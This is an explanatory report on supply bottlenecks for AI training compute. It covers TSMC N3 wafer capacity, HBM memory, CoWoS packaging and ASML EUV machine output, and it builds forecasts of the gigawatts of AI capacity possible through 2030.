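# Bottlenecks to scaling AI training: chip supply, factory capacity and undocumented know-how

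## What has to be built before an AI model can be trained

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the data it learns from. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train one model. Ordinary computer processors are far too slow to train a large model, so developers use *accelerators*, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Only three companies make chips at the most advanced level, and one of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes more than 90% of these chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. The amount of training compute available worldwide in a given year therefore depends partly on factories, machines, buildings and power plants.

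### From a training run back to the factory

Take an invented training run. A developer keeps 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, a model now about two generations old, busy for 100 days. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and we assume that the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data. Then:

training compute = 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

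A developer who wants ten times as much needs more accelerators, better ones, better use of them or more days.

The accelerators have to sit close together because data moves more slowly over longer distances. It moves inside a single chip at tens of terabytes a second, between chips in one rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at roughly a tenth of that. These figures come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chip and data-centre supply. A large run therefore needs a *data centre*, a building with racks, network cables, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The industry measures these sites by their power, so *a gigawatt of AI capacity* means the accelerators and supporting equipment that together draw one gigawatt. Patel counts only the power that the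 servers draw. Losses in transmission, conversion and cooling add another 20–30%, and a forecaster who compares his gigawatts with power-plant figures without adding this will underestimate the electricity needed.

An accelerator consists mainly of logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic to supply it with data. By Patel's figures, one stack of the newest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory along the same length of chip edge moves 0.06 to 0.13, so with ordinary memory most of the arithmetic units would be idle. *Advanced packaging* joins the logic and the HBM into one unit. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

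Both kinds of chip start as a *wafer*, a silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. Factory output is counted in wafers, but customers need working chips, so the *yield*, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters as much as the wafer count. A *process node* is a generation of chipmaking technology. TSMC's 3-nanometre generation is called N3, and *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Market Business News) explains that the nanometre label names the generation rather than the size of every feature. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that the main accelerator families, including those from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, were all moving to N3 in 2026. Three other firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the HBM.

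A chip factory, or *fab*, builds each chip in layers. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and prints a pattern on it with light. An N3 wafer goes through this about 70 times. The finest patterns need an *EUV machine*, a lithography tool that uses extreme-ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines for the commercial market. The equipment stands in a *cleanroom*, the fab's dust-free floor, where Patel says the air changes every three seconds. Nobody can install machines until the cleanroom exists. A finished fab then goes through a *ramp-up*, the period in which it raises its output and yield to their planned levels.

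The links in this chain differ in *lead time*, the time between ordering something and being able to use it. Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built one in eight months. A fab takes two to three years to build.

### The scarcest input sets the output

The inputs work only in combination, so an accelerator without memory or without electricity is useless. At any moment, one input is the *binding constraint*, which means that it limits output and that adding more of the others has no effect. The table gives invented numbers for one year and one type of accelerator.

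| Input | Needed per accelerator | Available this year | Accelerators this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | 2 | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 8 million | 1.0 million |
| Packaging slots | 1 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Data-centre power | 2 kilowatts | 3 gigawatts | 1.5 million |

Dividing each supply by the amount that one accelerator needs gives a limit on output. The lowest limit is 1.0 million accelerators, and HBM is the binding constraint, so doubling the number of logic chips would not increase output. Raising the supply of HBM by 20% would increase output by only 10%, because the packaging lines are full at 1.1 million accelerators. A common mistake is to apply the scarcest input's growth rate to the whole industry without checking which input will limit output next.

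According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC sizes its CoWoS lines to match its expected supply of N3 wafers, since unused packaging capacity would waste money. They also expect that if phone makers gave up some of their N3 wafers, accelerator companies would soon seek more HBM.

The table treats the recipe as fixed, which is true only in the short term. Designers can change how much memory an accelerator carries. Patel suggests that running chips at twice the power per square millimetre, with more elaborate cooling, might yield 20% more performance from the same silicon. The rule of the smallest number is therefore a good guide to next year but less reliable five years out.

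### Chips installed and chips made per year

"AI capacity" can mean either the *stock* of accelerators already installed or the *flow* of accelerators that factories make in a year. The stock limits what developers can train today, and a shortage of wafers limits the flow.

In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimated the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100 chip. Epoch AI put the power needed to run the whole stock at over 10 gigawatts, as The Decoder reported in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The invented training run above would occupy less than 1% of that stock. Most of the rest was in use for other work, such as answering users' requests, or belonged to other owners.

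Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed that year as in 2024. If the stock rose from 5 million to 15 million H100-equivalents, then 10 million were installed in 2025 and about 3.7 million in 2024. A ceiling on factory output slows the growth of the stock but does not stop it. If installations stayed at 10 million a year, the stock would still reach 25 million after one more year, a rise of 67%, and 35 million after two, a further 40% (ignoring chips that wear out).

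The computing power of AI chips sold can grow faster than the number of chips or wafers, because newer chips are more powerful. By October 2026, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which means doubling every nine months. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, increased its TPU shipments by about 65%, but the combined computing power of those shipments doubled. A forecast based on a limit on wafers therefore has to include the growth in computing power per wafer.

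### High prices and physical limits

A price rises when buyers want more than sellers offer at the old price, whether or not anyone can make more. Patel puts the full cost of running an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years, and says that some AI developers have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Those contracts moved existing chips to the customers who would pay most, but did not add to the supply.

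Memory followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Patel estimates that the price of phone memory rose from $3–4 to about $12 a gigabyte. He expects phone makers to sell fewer phones as a result, leaving more memory for AI. The higher price also gave memory manufacturers a reason to build fabs, but they had lost money in 2023 and had stopped building. Patel does not expect much new factory space before late 2027 or 2028, so until then high prices will mainly determine who gets the existing supply.

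A shortage can also exist with hardly any price rise. In June 2026 C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told shareholders that it would be a long time before the company could meet demand and that he would keep prices stable, as Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time ...’*. Accounts differ on how stable TSMC's prices have been, and a passage in *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the business newsletter Stratechery, describes the company as raising them. Either way, stable prices at TSMC would not show that it has spare wafers. Electricity, by contrast, can be expensive without limiting training. Patel estimates that if its price doubled, an hour on an H100 would cost about $1.50 instead of $1.40, and developers would pay the difference.

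### How the constraint has moved since 2023

According to industry accounts, the scarce input shifted roughly from advanced packaging around 2023 to power and data centres in 2024–25, and then to logic wafers and memory in 2026. This order comes mainly from SemiAnalysis. Patel describes it in the interview and Chiam and colleagues repeat it, but they work for the same firm, so the two sources are not independent.

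Packaging lines and data centres are comparatively simple and quick to build, so companies cleared those bottlenecks within a year or two by spending money on them. Chip supply could grow for a time without new fabs, because manufacturers shifted capacity from phones and personal computers to AI. By 2026, Patel argues, that reserve had run out, and Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. Further growth then depended on new fabs, which have the longest lead times in the supply chain.

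TSMC's investment record supports this. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT appeared, then rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, according to Stratechery. The company has budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But Wei said in January that this spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Investment decisions made in 2023 therefore largely set the physical limit on output in 2026. Stratechery considers those decisions rational because an empty fab could ruin TSMC, while a shortage mostly hurts its customers.

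Wei's remarks are the best evidence from outside SemiAnalysis. In January 2026 he said that cloud companies had told him to ignore everything else, because TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. An executive has little reason to claim falsely that his own company is holding up its customers. The same customers told him that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier, which suggests that power did not hold everyone back in 2025. It may have held back mainly the newer and smaller builders.

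By June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, was saying that the company was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Later in the year, at a ground-breaking in Arizona, he joked that his customers should complain to ASML and the other toolmakers, who were not delivering enough machines. *台積電董座魏哲家：沒有多餘晶圓了*, a report of the speech by the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, adds that the toolmakers were themselves short of memory and power-management chips because AI companies had reserved the supply. If so, the chip shortage was delaying the machines needed to relieve it. Packaging may also still be in short supply. Chiam and colleagues saw it easing in March, but Mint's report on the Arizona event called it a bottleneck again. The sequence of bottlenecks is best read as a list of what was scarcest for most buyers, and several inputs can be scarce at once.

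### Cheap engineering and scarce know-how

All of this growth depends on engineers, and AI systems may soon do a good deal of engineering at low cost. That raises two questions for forecasts of the supply of training compute.

Even if AI makes engineering labour cheap, building fabs and chipmaking machines still takes time. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional N3 fab in Taiwan, but even with customers waiting, it plans volume production only for the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report of the company's investor call. ASML assembles each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in pieces, then rebuilds and tests it there, which Patel says takes many months. Better engineering might shorten some of these steps, but it would speed up the physical work less, and it would not by itself persuade a cautious manufacturer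 to risk billions of dollars on demand that might not last.

*Can AI spread the know-how that only some people hold?* *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. Elon Musk has said he wants to build a fab making a million wafers a month, larger than any in existence. Patel, an outside analyst, thinks Musk could probably put up the cleanroom in a year or two, but doubts that he could quickly develop the process technology, which "has a lot of built-up knowledge". His judgement leaves open how much of that knowledge is unwritten and how much is merely secret. The difference matters because an *AI assistant*, a language-model system that answers engineers' questions or carries out tasks using a firm's own records, can pass on only what those records contain. Somebody must first get any unrecorded knowledge from the engineers or rediscover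 it in the fab.

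## Counting the chips that can be made: wafers, memory and packaging

To convert the number of wafers that factories can process into gigawatts of AI capacity, a forecaster needs to know how many wafers of each kind go into one gigawatt of a particular accelerator. In March 2026 Patel gave these figures for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, which was planned for release late that year. One gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from TSMC's older 5-nanometre generation, and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the standard type of memory chip, which manufacturers also use to build HBM.

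### Checking the recipe

A separate estimate from the same month makes it possible to test the N3 figure. Chiam and colleagues expect phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those went to accelerators instead, they calculate, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. Then:

0.25 × 437,000 ≈ 109,000 wafers

700,000 GPUs ÷ 109,000 wafers ≈ 6.4 GPUs per wafer

55,000 wafers × 6.4 ≈ 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt

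1 gigawatt ÷ 350,000 GPUs ≈ 2.8 kilowatts per GPU

The 2.8 kilowatts cover the GPU and its share of the processors, switches and other equipment around it. Since 0.7 million is rounded, anything from 2.6 to 3.1 kilowatts is consistent with it.

The two figures agree, but both come from models of accelerators, fabs and memory that SemiAnalysis sells, so their agreement shows only that the firm is consistent. The size of a wafer allows a rough independent check. A wafer is 300 millimetres across, and the largest chip that a lithography machine can print is 26 by 33 millimetres, so a wafer has the area of about 80 such chips. Even if a Rubin GPU needed four of them, one wafer would supply 20 sets, about three times the 6.4 in the calculation. The calculation must therefore include much more than the GPU itself. Rubin systems also use N3 for their central processors, for the switches that join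 the GPUs in a rack and for much of the networking. Some area is wasted at the wafer's round edge, and some chips do not work. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether all this explains the gap. If SemiAnalysis has overstated the number of wafers that each GPU needs, the gigawatt figures below are too low.

The recipe also applies to only one product. By Chiam and colleagues' numbers, a wafer yields about 14 of Google's TPU v7 accelerators, roughly twice the number of Rubin GPUs. Forecasts that count chips will therefore overstate production in years with many TPUs.

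### From wafers to gigawatts

In June 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times put TSMC's N3 capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). The article's headline gives the upper figure as "monthly production", a common error, since capacity is the number of wafers the lines could process in a month, not the number they actually process.

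Chiam and colleagues estimate AI's share of those wafers at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the processors and network chips that accompany the accelerators. The table uses 58% for 2026 and holds N3 capacity at its mid-2026 level in both years.

| Step | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers per year | 1.92–2.10 million | 1.92–2.10 million |
| AI's share | 58% | 86% |
| N3 wafers for AI | 1.11–1.22 million | 1.65–1.81 million |
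| Divided by 55,000 | 20–22 gigawatts | 30–33 gigawatts |
| DRAM wafers needed to match | 3.4–3.8 million | 5.1–5.6 million |

These results depend on several assumptions. The first column uses a capacity figure from June as the average for the whole year, although TSMC was adding capacity throughout. The phone estimate can be used to check this. Phones are the second-largest use of N3 after AI, and phones and general-purpose processors (CPUs) together account for most of the remaining 40%. Phones therefore take between 20% and 40% of the total, and if that share equals 437,000 wafers, annual output is between 1.1 and 2.2 million. The table's figure is near the top of that range. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to run its N3 lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, which supports a higher figure.

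The calculation also assumes every AI wafer goes into Rubin systems, although Google, Amazon and others use N3 too. Nvidia's large share limits the error. SemiAnalysis expects it to hold over 70% of N3 capacity by 2027, a figure Patel's interviewer quoted to him.

Timing causes more trouble, because the 20–22 gigawatts in the table are a year's worth of N3 chipmaking, not the capacity that data centres will switch on in 2026. A wafer spends months in the fab, and its chips then need packaging, testing and installation, so wafers that TSMC starts in late 2026 become working capacity in 2027. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new AI capacity in the United States in 2026, and much of that runs on Blackwell, which still outsells Rubin that year. TSMC makes Blackwell on a process from its 5-nanometre family, so Blackwell capacity is additional to the table's figure.

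The table leaves out any growth in N3 in 2027. TSMC is building new N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Of those with published dates, only Arizona starts in 2027, in the third quarter, and Japan follows in 2028, as UDN reported from the company's October investor call. Most of the extra N3 wafers in 2027 will have to come from existing fabs. In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that the company was converting 5-nanometre machines to N3 and getting more wafers out of every fab. Converted machines no longer make the 5-nanometre wafers that Blackwell and a small part of each Rubin system need, so a forecaster who adds these machines to N3 capacity has to subtract them from 5-nanometre capacity.

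An estimate from outside SemiAnalysis suggests that 30–33 gigawatts may be too low. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts that manufacturers will ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The wafers in the table's second column would yield about 11 million Rubin GPUs, or about 24 million TPUs if TSMC made nothing else. New N3 capacity and accelerators on other nodes explain part of the difference. The rest may arise because the recipe uses too many wafers per chip, which the size of the wafer also suggests.

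### How short N3 is

At the ground-breaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Wei told his customers, "I don’t have any more wafers to share with you." Mint reports that he was joking. Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, replied a few minutes later that she could not leave the stage without asking for more. The joke is weak evidence of a shortage, but others have described one more seriously. Patel says that when Google asked TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5–10% for 2026. He says he pieced this account together from supply-chain data. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said all three were still short.

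The size of the shortage is harder to estimate. In June, 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reported that a Taiwanese brokerage expected demand to exceed TSMC's supply by 15–20% in 2027. Estimates like this depend on what customers say they want. Wei warned analysts in July that he believed every customer told him the truth, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". Several cloud companies may be planning to win the same business, and each orders chips as if it will succeed. TSMC therefore estimates demand itself and checks the progress of customers' data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage. Because the sum of unfilled orders overstates the shortage, a forecaster gets a better number by starting from the wafers that TSMC can make, as the table does.

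### Why memory takes more wafers than logic

Each Rubin GPU, with its share of the surrounding system, uses about half a wafer of DRAM (170,000 wafers for 350,000 GPUs), mainly because of HBM. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. They expect the ratio to reach nearly four with HBM4, which Rubin uses, and to rise further with HBM4's successor in 2027.

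Design and yield both reduce how much usable HBM a wafer provides. Each chip in an HBM stack needs many vertical connections through the silicon and a much wider interface than an ordinary memory chip, and these take up space that could have held data. The manufacturer then bonds 8 or 12 chips into a stack, and a single bad layer can ruin it. If each layer had a 98% chance of working (an invented figure), 85% of 8-layer stacks would work, but only 78% of 12-layer stacks. Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and one of Google's next TPUs all use 12 layers. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second on each connection, which memory makers struggle to achieve with acceptable yields. SK Hynix and Samsung are closer to that speed than Micron, according to Chiam and colleagues.

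By their figures, 27.7 billion gigabits is about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand, which implies that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits. Because HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it takes between 23% and 28% of the wafers. Demand per accelerator is also rising. Rubin carries 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell chips, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will carry about four times as much as Rubin. The ordinary memory attached to each Nvidia CPU triples, from 512 to 1,536 gigabytes.

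Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would give up to four times as many bits per wafer, but it would make accelerators much slower. Patel sees little demand for slower answers at lower prices, because the most valuable work is usually urgent.

In March 2026, Patel, an outside analyst, expected no meaningful new memory fabs before late 2027 or 2028. He said that in the meantime Micron had bought a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, and that SK Hynix and Samsung were adding capacity at their existing sites. The manufacturers' quarterly statements are a better source for when production will start at each site.

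Manufacturers may not switch even their existing lines to HBM. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary memory, so manufacturers had a reason to make more of it. But by March 2026 the price of ordinary memory had risen so far that its profit margins matched or exceeded those on HBM under existing contracts. Chiam and colleagues expect that accelerator companies will have to pay more in the 2027 contracts to get a larger share of the wafers.

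### Packaging estimates that disagree

The easing in packaging constraints that Chiam and colleagues saw in March had ended by July, at least for some customers. When an analyst asked Wei about a rival packaging technology from Intel, he replied that TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He said he would welcome the alternative because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. This implies that some customers would have bought more wafers if they could have had them packaged.

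One reason for the change is that accelerators now share the packaging lines with AMD's and Nvidia's newest server CPUs, which also need advanced packaging. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor, two specialist packaging companies, to handle advanced packaging for 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, because TSMC's lines are full. Testing also takes longer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Blackwell needs three to four times as much test time as the generation before it, and that Rubin could need up to seven times as much. It also reports that machines now take up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. TSMC had not confirmed the price increase in the headline. According to Focus Taiwan, it told investors in October only that demand for CoWoS remained strong and that it would ensure sufficient capacity.

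Published estimates of CoWoS capacity differ widely, and none of those described here is TSMC's own. Tom's Hardware cites figures from TrendForce, a market-research firm. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) cites the newspaper China Times, and TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) cites unspecified Taiwanese press reports. The brokerage that estimated TSMC's supply gap also published a forecast.

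| Estimate, in CoWoS wafers a month | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in Tom's Hardware | over 106,000 | 227,000 | |
| China Times, in Asianet Newsable | over 130,000 | 200,000 | |
| Taiwanese press, in TecnoAndroid | 130,000 (year-end) | | 260,000 (year-end) |
| Brokerage, in 聯合新聞網 | | 180,000 (year-end) | 220,000 (year-end) |

Capacity more than doubles in 2027 on TrendForce's numbers but grows by about half on those of China Times. The two may still imply almost the same output for the year. If both describe the end of each year and capacity rises steadily in between, the average for 2027 is about 166,000 wafers a month on TrendForce's numbers and 165,000 on those of China Times. TSMC would then package about 2.0 million wafers in the year, 8% less than the 2.165 million that DIGITIMES expects its customers to want. If the figures are instead averages for the whole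 of 2027, TSMC would have 11% to 26% more capacity than it needs. The forecast of a shortage therefore depends on whether the figures are year-end or average, which the news reports leave out. The usual mistake is to multiply a year-end figure by twelve, which would overstate 2027 output by about 20% with the China Times numbers.

Packaging wafers do not convert into accelerators at a fixed rate either, because packages are growing. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of the 26 million accelerators in 2027, or about 22 million, which is roughly ten per wafer. TSMC's largest packages in mass production cover 5.5 times the area of the biggest printable chip, and the company plans to reach 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). If every package grew from 5.5 to 9.5 times that area, even TrendForce's doubling of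 wafers would produce only about 24% more packages. Each package would hold more computing power, so a forecaster should convert both packaging and logic to computing power or gigawatts before comparing them.

Other companies will do some of the packaging work. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that Intel's technology could handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. GlobalFoundries, another American chipmaker, has agreed to make silicon interposers, the layer that connects the chips inside a CoWoS package, but it won't increase production until the first half of 2028.

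### What phones and PCs can give up

Until new fabs open, the main way to make more AI chips is to shift existing capacity away from consumer electronics. Based on the recipe for logic, a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers in 2026 would support about 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems, adding roughly 10% to the 20–22 gigawatts in the table. Shifting 5% of the phone wafers would add 0.4 gigawatts, and shifting all of them would add about 8 gigawatts.

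Memory is easier to misjudge, partly because a bit of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if consumer device sales fell by 25%, the DRAM this released would equal nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits. Using the same wafer area to make HBM would cover only 20–27% of that demand. In their more moderate case, a 10% fall in sales, it would cover 8–11%. Not all of the released capacity would go to HBM, because servers need more ordinary memory as well. Manufacturers have also already included some of it in their plans. Chiam and colleagues believe that Samsung has allowed for a 10–15% fall in consumer demand, so adding the released memory to a forecast based on Samsung's plans may count it twice.

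Forecasts of how far consumer demand will fall differ, even within SemiAnalysis. In the same month that Chiam and colleagues took a 10–15% decline as their base case, Patel projected that phone sales would fall from about 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, a drop of 27%, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. He expects the cuts to fall mainly on cheap phones, which contain little memory, so phones' total memory use would fall by a smaller percentage than sales. Patel also says that consumer devices use more than half of all memory, while his colleagues' scenarios imply about 28% of DRAM. Device makers can also put less memory in each device. Wang reported in June that Wei expected PC makers to do this.

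If supplies of logic and HBM each grow by 10%, accelerator output can grow by 10% rather than 20%, because each accelerator needs both. The extra accelerators also need packaging. At ten GPUs per wafer, 700,000 extra GPUs need about 70,000 CoWoS wafers. That is more than half of one month's capacity in 2026 on either estimate, and that capacity was already full. If there is no spare packaging capacity, the extra logic and HBM don't increase accelerator output that year.

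The shift can also happen only once. SemiAnalysis forecasts that non-AI customers will be down to 14% of N3 output by 2027, enough for about 5 gigawatts of AI chips if AI took all of it. Part of this decline is voluntary, since Apple and other phone makers are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre generation, whose capacity Wei expects to more than double in 2027. Once the phone makers have left, further growth on N3 depends on new cleanrooms and, towards the end of the decade, on the supply of EUV machines.

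## Finding the ceiling set by lithography machines

The N3, 5-nanometre and DRAM wafers needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity all require time on an EUV machine, and ASML can make only a limited number of machines each year. A forecaster can therefore find an upper limit on AI capacity by counting the machines, even for years so far ahead that chipmakers have not yet announced their fabs. Patel used this method in March 2026 to argue that EUV machines would become the binding constraint by 2028 or 2029.

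### Why EUV machines are slow to make

Inside an EUV machine, light reflects off a *mask*, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print very fine lines in a single exposure. Older *DUV machines* use deep-ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, so they need several exposures to print the finest patterns (*multi-patterning*).

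Each of the main parts is difficult to make. The light comes from droplets of molten tin, which a laser hits several times until they emit extreme ultraviolet. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds this source. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors from many extremely thin layers. A small defect or an error in the curve spoils the image. The layers normally alternate between molybdenum and silicon, though Patel, speaking from memory, said molybdenum and ruthenium. He also estimates that each machine has roughly 18 mirrors, or around a thousand a year for 60 machines, and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. If he is right, even roughly, the volume is too small for mass production, and the staff are too specialised for Zeiss to double their number quickly.

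Two moving stages hold the mask and the wafer. They travel in opposite directions while the machine scans one small area, then stop and move to the next. Patel says each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres, so the error in each moving part must be less than one nanometre.

ASML cannot raise output unless its suppliers, and their suppliers, do so too. In March, Patel thought these companies considered an increase from 60 to 100 machines a year very ambitious. ASML has since moved faster than he expected. In an April interview published with its first-quarter results, ASML (2026) said it planned to make at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July it expected to make 65 in 2026 and about 85 in 2027. It shipped 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), so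 the July forecast implies that output will rise by nearly half in one year.

Floor space may limit how long ASML can keep raising output. Christophe Fouquet, the company's chief executive, told analysts in July that the increases planned for 2027 and 2028 would fit in its existing cleanrooms. ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September but will not complete the first phase until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026).

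### Patel's estimate

About 20 of the 70 or so lithography steps on an N3 wafer use EUV. Patel's calculation for one gigawatt of Rubin systems is:

N3 wafers: 55,000 × 20 ≈ 1.1 million EUV exposures

all wafers, including 5-nanometre and DRAM: about 2 million exposures

one machine: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5

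He does not break down the 0.9 million exposures that are not for N3. DRAM must account for most of them, at about five exposures per wafer, because the recipe includes so few 5-nanometre wafers.

Patel estimates that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He adds 70 for 2026 and 80 for 2027, rising to just over 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, those machines could print the chips for 200 gigawatts a year if they printed nothing else. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

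It takes 3.5 machines to support a gigawatt *every year*, because a machine keeps printing long after its first year. The ceiling therefore comes from dividing the whole installed stock by 3.5. Counting only 100 new machines would give 29 gigawatts, about a seventh of what the whole stock could support.

Higher prices would do little to reduce demand for the machines. Patel estimates that the 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt of AI capacity cost $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion, and the same machines can serve another gigawatt the following year. He said in March that ASML had never raised its prices faster than its machines' performance improved. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company saw room to charge more, although TSMC was resisting. By October, ASML had finished price talks with its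 main customers, and orders still exceeded its output.

### Testing the 75 wafers an hour

ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Patel does not explain the difference. Older, slower machines still in use probably explain part of it. A fab may also use more light per exposure than ASML assumes in its rating, which slows the machine down.

TSMC's N3 lines offer a rough test. They can process about 2 million wafers a year, which takes about 40 million EUV exposures. At Patel's rate, this requires 65 to 71 machines, around a quarter of the 250 to 300 in existence. At ASML's rated speed, with the same uptime, it would require about 22 machines, or 8%. Unless other chips and memory filled the remaining 92%, many machines would be idle, which is hard to reconcile with Fouquet's remark in October that customers ask for more machines every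 day. The true average speed is therefore probably well below the rating, but the test is too rough to establish whether it is 75 or, say, 100. At 100, every ceiling below would be a third higher.

### The estimate with ASML's newer plans

ASML said in July that it would raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. The 30% refers to the number of machines. ASML's press release (2026) applies it to "2026 low NA EUV capacity of around 65", where "low NA" means the standard type of EUV machine, and Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes finance chief Roger Dassen as saying that it meant "boxes". Because faster models will make up a larger share of shipments in 2027, he expected the machines shipped that year to have about 45% more wafer capacity than those shipped in 2026. Both percentages compare ASML's output in 2027 with its output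 in 2026, so neither is the growth rate of the world's EUV capacity. If chipmakers have 315 to 365 machines at the end of 2026, another 85 in 2027 will increase the number by 23–27%.

By October, ASML expected that even this planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The company said it was looking for ways to exceed the second 30%, but it gave no new target. A lack of orders is therefore unlikely to limit shipments in either year, so a forecaster can use ASML's planned output to estimate them.

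The table starts from Patel's 250 to 300 machines. It assumes shipments stay at 110 per year after 2028, since ASML has published no figure for those years. It counts each machine from the January after it ships, to allow for the months of installation.

| Year | Machines shipped | Machines in place in January | Ceiling if all served AI, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 250–300 | 71–86 |
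| 2027 | 85 | 315–365 | 90–104 |
| 2028 | 110 | 400–450 | 114–129 |
| 2029 | 110 (assumed) | 510–560 | 146–160 |
| 2030 | 110 (assumed) | 620–670 | 177–191 |

ASML would pass Patel's figure of just over 100 machines a year in 2028, two years earlier than he expected. Yet the ceiling for 2030 is below his 200 gigawatts, because he counts machines that ship during 2030 as if they ran all year. Without them, his total would be about 600 machines, or 171 gigawatts. ASML's faster expansion raises that lower figure by at most 12%. Even large changes in shipments take years to have much effect, because machines already in fabs make up so much of the 2030 total.

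### What would raise or lower the ceiling

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 177–191 |
| Count all 110 machines shipped in 2030 | 209–223 |
| ASML ships 143 machines in 2029 (another 30% rise) | 187–201 |
| Machines average 10% more wafers an hour | 195–211 |
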